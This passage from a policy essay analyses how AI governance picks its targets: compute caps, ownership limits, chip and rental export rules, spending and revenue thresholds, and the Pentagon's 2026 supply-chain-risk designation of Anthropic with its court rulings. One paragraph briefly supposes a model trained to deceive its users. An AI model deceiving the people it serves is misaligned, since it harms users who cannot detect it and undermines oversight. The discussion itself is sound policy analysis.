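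The Singapore company's 1,000 H100s are 62.5 times the limit. The Australian owner could keep them in Malaysia if Malaysia joined the treaty and declared the site. The company still could not train the same model there, because the training run would use 3.1 × 10^24 operations, more than three times the maximum. The chips would reach that maximum after 29 days. On 16 unmonitored chips, the full run would take more than 15 years and would still be illegal. The company's nationality and owners would make no difference.

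At the same speed, 16 chips would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations, so one could object that they are no threat. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly because a developer could combine many small clusters, which is also why they limit memory and connection speeds. They also expect better algorithms to achieve more with each operation. Their answer is reasonable if one secret project could kill everyone, but a government that only wanted to keep leading models from a foreign army would have no good reason to inspect university laboratories.

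Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, if it compensates the owners. They put the cost of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so compensating an owner of 1,000 would have cost around $31 million. Moving the chips to a monitored site but letting the owner keep title might cost much less, though a court could decide that this also counts as taking property.

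### Whether limiting ownership limits control

The usual argument for ownership limits is that shareholders choose the directors, who choose the managers, who decide what the company trains and whom it serves. A government that removes a foreign shareholder therefore removes that shareholder's power over the technology. This is broadly right for an ordinary company with one majority owner, such as the Singapore company. The rules differ in how much of that power they cover.

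| Rule | Ownership | Control | Possession | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US outbound rule in force | Restricts stakes in covered Chinese developers | Bars extra rights attached to exempt shares | Does not address it | Allows it through listed shares |
| CFIUS | No fixed limit | The main test | Can review stakes that give access to technical secrets | Usually allows passive stakes |
| TikTok law | Limit of 20% | Forbids it | Allows a copy of the algorithm, but not joint operation | Allows it below 20% |
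| Draft treaty | Restricts countries that don't join | Inspectors check how people use the chips | Limit of 16 H100s outside declared sites | Does not address it |

One objection to ownership limits is that control can change hands without a sale of shares. A contract can give an outsider the right to choose managers, and a lease gives the Singapore company everything it needs from the chips. A lender can have great influence too, as Apex may have had over Megaspeed through its reported advance payments. Under the outbound rule, a loan secured by shares isn't an investment, but it can become one if the borrower defaults and the lender takes the shares.

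A rule that covers only sales of assets would also miss licenses. In 2022 the British government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensor technology to a Chinese company, although the university would have kept its patents. The government could do this because British law lets it review anyone's acquisition of a right to use an asset.

Small stakes can also carry unusual rights. In 2021 a Chinese state fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. That stake is below every percentage limit in use today.

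The opposite objection is that owners may have little control over how a company operates. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights and no seat on the board. Forcing such an investor to sell would change little except who gets the profits. Even a majority owner may not know enough to direct the engineers, who could leave and start again elsewhere.

Drafters usually respond by adding a clause on control, as the Treasury has in its October proposal. The clause covers the contracts and the special shares, but investors still have to find evidence of control. It also can't do much about dependence. TikTok's American owners could hold every share and still need ByteDance's permission to use the algorithm.

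## How the choice of target changes who is reached

Ownership limits don't cover contracts, loans or licenses, and a restriction on any other part of the AI supply chain also has gaps. The table compares eight possible targets, using a version of each from a law or proposal. The row on weights uses ECCN 4E091, which BIS never enforced.

| Target | Activity restricted | Who must comply | What it misses | What it catches needlessly | The Singapore company |
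|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Shipping or reselling fast chips | Chip makers, exporters, resellers | Rentals; chips just below the limit | A weather service's order | Exporters need a license to send it H100s |
| Rented compute | Supplying a data center that gives Chinese companies over 12 million TPP | Exporters, data center operators | Small or unlinked clusters; data centers in the United States | A Chinese company's large medical model | 1,000 chips in Malaysia need a license; 757 already there don't |
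| Weights | Sending a closed model's weights abroad | Whoever holds the weights | Published weights; distillation | A transfer to a Brazilian hospital | Not covered, because it published its weights |
| Model access | Letting foreigners use a closed model | The developer | Open-weight models; false accounts | A French radiologist at an American hospital | Its staff would have lost Fable 5 in June 2026 |
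| Hosting | Using certain Chinese models on government systems | Agencies, contractors | Private use; under some bans, renamed models | R1 on a computer with no internet connection | Depends on the ban, and on whether it built on DeepSeek's model |
| Ownership | Buying stakes in Chinese developers | American investors | Most loans; licenses; copies of a model | A small private stake with no influence | An American fund may buy 5% but must notify the Treasury |
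| Use | Working toward a forbidden purpose | Users, and suppliers who know the purpose | Hidden purposes; later changes of use | Little, if the purpose is narrow | Not covered, on the facts given |
| Named company | Dealing with a listed company | Its suppliers or its customers, depending on the list | Unlisted rivals; new subsidiaries | The company's harmless business | Not covered, because nobody has listed it |

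Only the rule on rented compute seriously hinders the Singapore company's training run, and the company can avoid it by using fewer chips for longer. A government that restricted only weights, or only government use of Chinese models, would have had no control over the training.

The table also shows a trade-off between ease of application and precision. An exporter can apply the chip rule with a data sheet and a customer's address, but it applies equally to a weather service and a weapons laboratory. A rule on use can distinguish between them, but only if someone finds out what each is doing.

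### Restricting a use

A restriction on use depends on what somebody does with AI. For example, the US outbound investment rule forbids investment in Chinese companies that develop AI for military use, however little computing power they need. Section 744.22 of the US export regulations, which deals with military intelligence, is another example.

Rules that target use reach fewer people because hardly anyone has a forbidden purpose. A ban on shipping H100s to a country affects every bank and university there, while a ban on using them to design missiles does not affect the banks. Schuett's comparison of definitions supports this, since only definitions by use passed the test for over-inclusion.

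But outsiders usually can't tell what computing power is being used for. The Australian data center owner can count chip-hours, but the same hours could produce a translation model or one that sorts satellite images for an army. The purpose can also change. If the Shenzhen parent gave the finished model to a military contractor a year later, nobody in Malaysia could have known during training. BIS faced this problem when it exempted commercial recommender systems, because the data center's owner then has to know which chips are running a recommender.

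A supplier can rely on the customer's word or monitor what the customer does. Ansari points out that identity checks suit large customers who commit to long computing jobs. People use finished models, by contrast, through enormous numbers of small requests, many generated by software, and reading those requests intrudes far more on privacy than inspecting a training run. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how models run. Commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is a serious weakness for rules aimed at foreign armies.

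Monitoring also affects people whom the rule doesn't restrict. Suppose 10 of a developer's 10,000 customers have a forbidden purpose, and a filter catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the others. The filter would flag about 200 innocent customers, or 96% of everyone flagged. Any search for something rare has this problem.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, dispute the idea that rules on use are light. They cite a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required written risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the job. (Their example is a small business, although by their own account the bill exempted those among users.)

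This is a good objection to defining a use as broadly as Texas proposed, but a weak one to a ban on designing missiles. Their other objection applies even to narrow rules. If training has made a model tend to deceive people, its users can't detect the problem and may be the victims, so it makes little sense to put the legal duty on them.

### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would put the main duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models. A company that passed some size threshold would have to manage the risks of all its frontier work, including work that never becomes a product.

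One argument is that models are a poor basis for deciding whom a law covers. Training compute has become a worse guide to capability and is hard to define. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a regulator has to decide whether repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing its customers use might count as training. A model above the compute threshold might also produce a more efficient design for a successor that stays below it.

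Lawmakers could regulate AI by its dangerous abilities, such as a strong tendency to deceive, instead of by compute. But a developer could then stay outside the law by not testing for those abilities. This seems to me the strongest objection, because governments still depend on developers to discover most of what is known about these risks.

They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method from a careless developer and use it to build a powerful model of its own. A developer might have one model that can carry out long tasks but lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the two together might not be, and rules about individual models would not cover the combination.

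Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products, however, can become risky overnight if the bank makes a mistake, so much of banking law applies to the bank as a whole. AI developers are like banks in that they keep changing their models, their security and how they use AI internally.

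Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, and expect that group to change more slowly than the models do. Events in 2026 support this view. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. A spending test would still have covered Anthropic.

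However, a spending test would miss cheap imitators. At an assumed price of $2 to $3 an hour for each chip, the Singapore company's training run cost between $4.3 million and $6.5 million, less than 1% of the proposed limit. Distillation and better algorithms let developers like this one approach what the leaders could do a year or two earlier. Missing them may be acceptable if the law is meant to supervise whoever reaches a new ability first, but not if it is meant to keep the ability from spreading.

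Caputo (2025) argues that regulators can identify the leading developers fairly easily as long as progress depends on ever larger pretraining runs, because they can track the resources those runs need. Caputo saw growing evidence in early 2025 that this period was ending. That looks premature, because OpenAI's pretraining results have improved unusually fast since February 2026. But if small teams could make frontier models cheaply, tests based on spending and on compute would both fail.

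The test also has to define which spending counts. The sample law includes work meant to give a model reasoning abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This revives the dispute about human intelligence that led Schuett to advise lawmakers against defining AI at all. The definition would probably matter little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which would exceed $1 billion under any reasonable one. But a car maker that spends $1.2 billion on self-driving software and general-purpose robots would have a strong incentive to describe its research as narrow.

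### California's revenue test

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing and following a plan for catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Revenue is easier to check than research spending, because companies already report it to tax authorities and usually have it audited. A revenue test also exempts a university or small startup that trains a very large model. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a rich company can't avoid the duties by moving its researchers into a subsidiary with no sales.

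But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell could train the most capable model in the world and remain exempt from the heaviest duties. A company whose revenue grew from $200 million to $4 billion in one year would be exempt until the following January. And because a developer must meet both tests, a rich one that trained all its models with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the law.

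*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary". It recommends deciding what a policy should achieve before choosing a threshold, and mentions compute and the number of users as possible measures. The number of users suits a rule on reporting accidents, since a widely used model can harm more people, but it does not work for a rule that has to apply before release.

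They also want governments to be able to replace a measure that stops working, not just adjust its threshold. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment of its thresholds, according to the Center for Data Innovation, while the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds directly. The Commission can therefore respond faster when training becomes more efficient. A company planning a two-year project might prefer California's approach, because only the legislature can change who is covered.

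### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also restrict dealings with one named company. The Entity List restricts a company as a buyer by limiting what others may send it. In 2026 the Pentagon restricted Anthropic as a supplier by designating it a "supply chain risk".

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began with a restriction on use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits technically, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow them.

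On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3 under two statutes.

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from "covered systems", which are national security systems such as those for intelligence work, military command or weapons. Suppose a manufacturer sells pumps to the Navy and uses Claude to write its advertisements. Section 3252 doesn't affect the advertisements, because they have nothing to do with a covered system. Under Hegseth's announcement, the manufacturer would have had to stop using Claude altogether, and it couldn't have sold Anthropic a pump for its office building.

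A Pentagon memorandum of March 5 fell between these readings. It gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and applied the prohibition to all contracts with defense companies. The pump manufacturer could keep using Claude for advertising but might have had to stop using it for Navy work, even if that work involved no national security system.

Lawyers quickly favored the narrow reading. Mayer Brown (2026) explained that the relevant contract clauses apply only to the performance of covered defense contracts and do not restrict a contractor's other business with Anthropic. Anthropic similarly argued that the designation "cannot affect how contractors use Claude to serve other customers", as quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

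The government conceded in court that no statute authorized the wider ban, but didn't withdraw it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the ban had legal consequences anyway, because the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly refusing contracts to companies that ignored it. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that reinstating the measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients. A ban with no legal basis can evidently still change behavior if the official who announces it is also an important customer.

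The courts have also disagreed about whether Anthropic fits the definition of a supply chain risk. Section 3252 defines it as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that this means covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms isn't an adversary. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Lin found that Anthropic can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still buy AI from another supplier.

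The other statute, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the same 2018 law that DHS used against DeepSeek. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* describes it as the broader of the two, and it covers ordinary information technology as well as national security systems. Challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

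On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skillfully operating or controlling something, so Anthropic's conduct could qualify without a bad motive.

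Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce license terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. The dissent seems more persuasive on the text, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts usually read such a general phrase in light of the specific words before it.

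The two rulings can coexist because they concern different statutes. Lin's decision set aside the section 3252 designation and the ban on commercial dealings, while the section 4713 designation still keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon purchases it covers. The pump manufacturer can therefore use Claude for its advertisements, but it has to check its contracts before using Claude for Navy work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because the full court has reversed several panels that sided with the executive branch since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

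Naming a company raises separate questions about who qualifies for the label and what consequences it has. For now, the courts have kept the consequences fairly narrow, but the D.C. Circuit has allowed the label to be applied to many more suppliers. Even Hegseth's wording might not have covered every connection with the company. If the Pentagon designated the Singapore company in the same terms, an American defense contractor could argue that downloading its free weights isn't a commercial activity.

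### Where restricted activity goes

People who lose one way of doing something usually look for the next best. Economists call this substitution, and it determines how much a restriction achieves. For a customer who obeys the law, the burden is roughly:

burden = cost of the best option still allowed − cost of the option restricted

This formula includes the value of the restricted activity only when the customer has no acceptable alternative. A rule can therefore block a contract worth millions and leave the customer only slightly worse off.

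If BIS refuses the Singapore company a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, the company can rent 757 chips there and finish in 119 days, a delay of 29 days. It can also rent all 1,000 in Arizona, where the November rule doesn't apply, and lose only the time needed to arrange a new contract. For a company that wanted 50,000 chips for 90 days, the same work would take more than 16 years on 757 chips, so its only practical alternative would be Arizona, if an American data center had the room. The exemption for American data centers therefore matters much more for large projects, which are the ones BIS is most worried about, than for small ones.

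Companies have already responded to restrictions on AI in several ways. Nvidia designed the A800 and then the H20 to stay within successive chip limits, and Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips rented them abroad. Chinese companies that couldn't openly use American models allegedly used false accounts or bought records of other people's conversations with those models. Manus moved to Singapore before Meta bought it.

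Users displaced by a restriction can become easier or harder for the government to control. Chinese developers who moved from Malaysian data centers to American ones would come under more US control, but if they switched from a closed American model to open weights on their own machines, nobody could monitor or stop them. Ansari cites Gomes's argument that restricting access to open-weight models without also controlling hardware only displaces the risk. How much displacement matters depends on how good the alternatives are. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a customer forced to switch loses some ability but can still do most ordinary work.

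The best-known estimate of substitution, cited by IAPS, is that China could be renting computing power equal to 670,000 H100s. It concerns the period before the November rule. Chip controls don't account for all of that capacity, because Chinese companies also serve customers in Southeast Asia and would have rented some there anyway. Isolating the effect of the controls would require comparing the growth of Chinese companies' rentals with that of similar companies from countries that could buy chips freely.

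Events since the rule took effect on November 19 provide even less evidence so far. By early December it had been in force for just over two weeks, and data centers that already served Chinese customers have until February 17 to get a license. Chinese rentals could fall before then because companies are being cautious, or rise because they are using the time they have left. Announcements of canceled or relocated data centers are also poor evidence, because they mostly reflect expectations and companies often change such plans for other reasons, such as a shortage of electricity.

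Better evidence should be available by late 2027, if anyone collects it. An unusual number of data centers providing Chinese customers with just under the limit of 12 million TPP, or 700 to 757 H100s, would show that companies had adjusted to the rule, though not how much computing they had given up. Tax researchers use the same method when they count people who report incomes just below the level at which a higher tax begins. Researchers would also need figures for Chinese rentals inside the United States, or they would count customers who had moved their rentals there as having stopped. Data center operators have these figures but rarely publish them.

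### Precise rules and broad standards

A government that expects substitution can write a precise rule and update it as people adapt, or write a broad standard that covers the alternatives from the start. The limit of 12 million TPP is a precise rule. The BIS requirement that data centers carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and the ban on "otherwise manipulating" a product are broad standards.

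A precise rule is predictable. The Australian owner can count 757 chips and know before signing a contract whether the limit applies, and an official who dislikes the customer can't change the result. But a precise rule also lets companies stay just inside the limit. ByteDance kept 19.9% of TikTok's American business under a law with a limit of 20%, and Nvidia designed the H20 to score just below the second tier of the chip controls. Neither company broke the rule by doing so, and lawmakers who choose a number have to expect people to use whatever it allows.

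Updating the threshold helps only if the regulator acts quickly. BIS took a year to replace the test that the A800 had passed, while Nvidia sold the chip in China. Frequent changes also reduce the predictability that justified a precise rule, since many of the regulations that apply to a data center change during its lifetime.

Standards are harder to evade because people can't tell exactly where they end, but that vagueness also lets officials be lenient. A president who opposed the TikTok deal could have rejected it under the law's ban on any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, but Trump wanted the deal and approved it. The cases about Anthropic show that a vague standard can also be applied too broadly, since a phrase from a list about sabotage now covers a supplier's refusal to drop two contract terms.

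Schuett and colleagues treat the choice between principles and specific rules as a matter of degree that can differ for each requirement. They favor starting with principles for frontier developers and expect the law to become more specific as regulators learn which safety practices work. They say this advice assumes, among other things, that developers can cope with legal uncertainty and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. Where these assumptions don't hold, they accept that more specific rules may be better.

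The assumption about uncertainty is reasonable for Anthropic or OpenAI, but much less so for a small reseller with an order to ship this week. If the reseller can't tell whether its checks count as "robust", it will probably turn away some lawful customers. The standard then affects more people than its drafters intended, and those customers will rarely find out why they were turned away.

Drafters can combine the two approaches by using a number to decide who is covered and a standard to catch evasion. The November rule does this by adding broader wording on linked data centers and intermediaries to its limit on computing power. The combination works best if the standard applies only to people who are trying to get around the number. An operator with 300 H100s and no links to other sites should be able to ignore the rule, but the due diligence requirement doesn't clearly exempt it. BIS could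 fix this by stating that operators with less than 12 million TPP in total need not investigate their customers under section 744.24. A few dishonest operators would probably hide their links to other sites, but thousands of small ones would no longer have to ask customers about their ownership.
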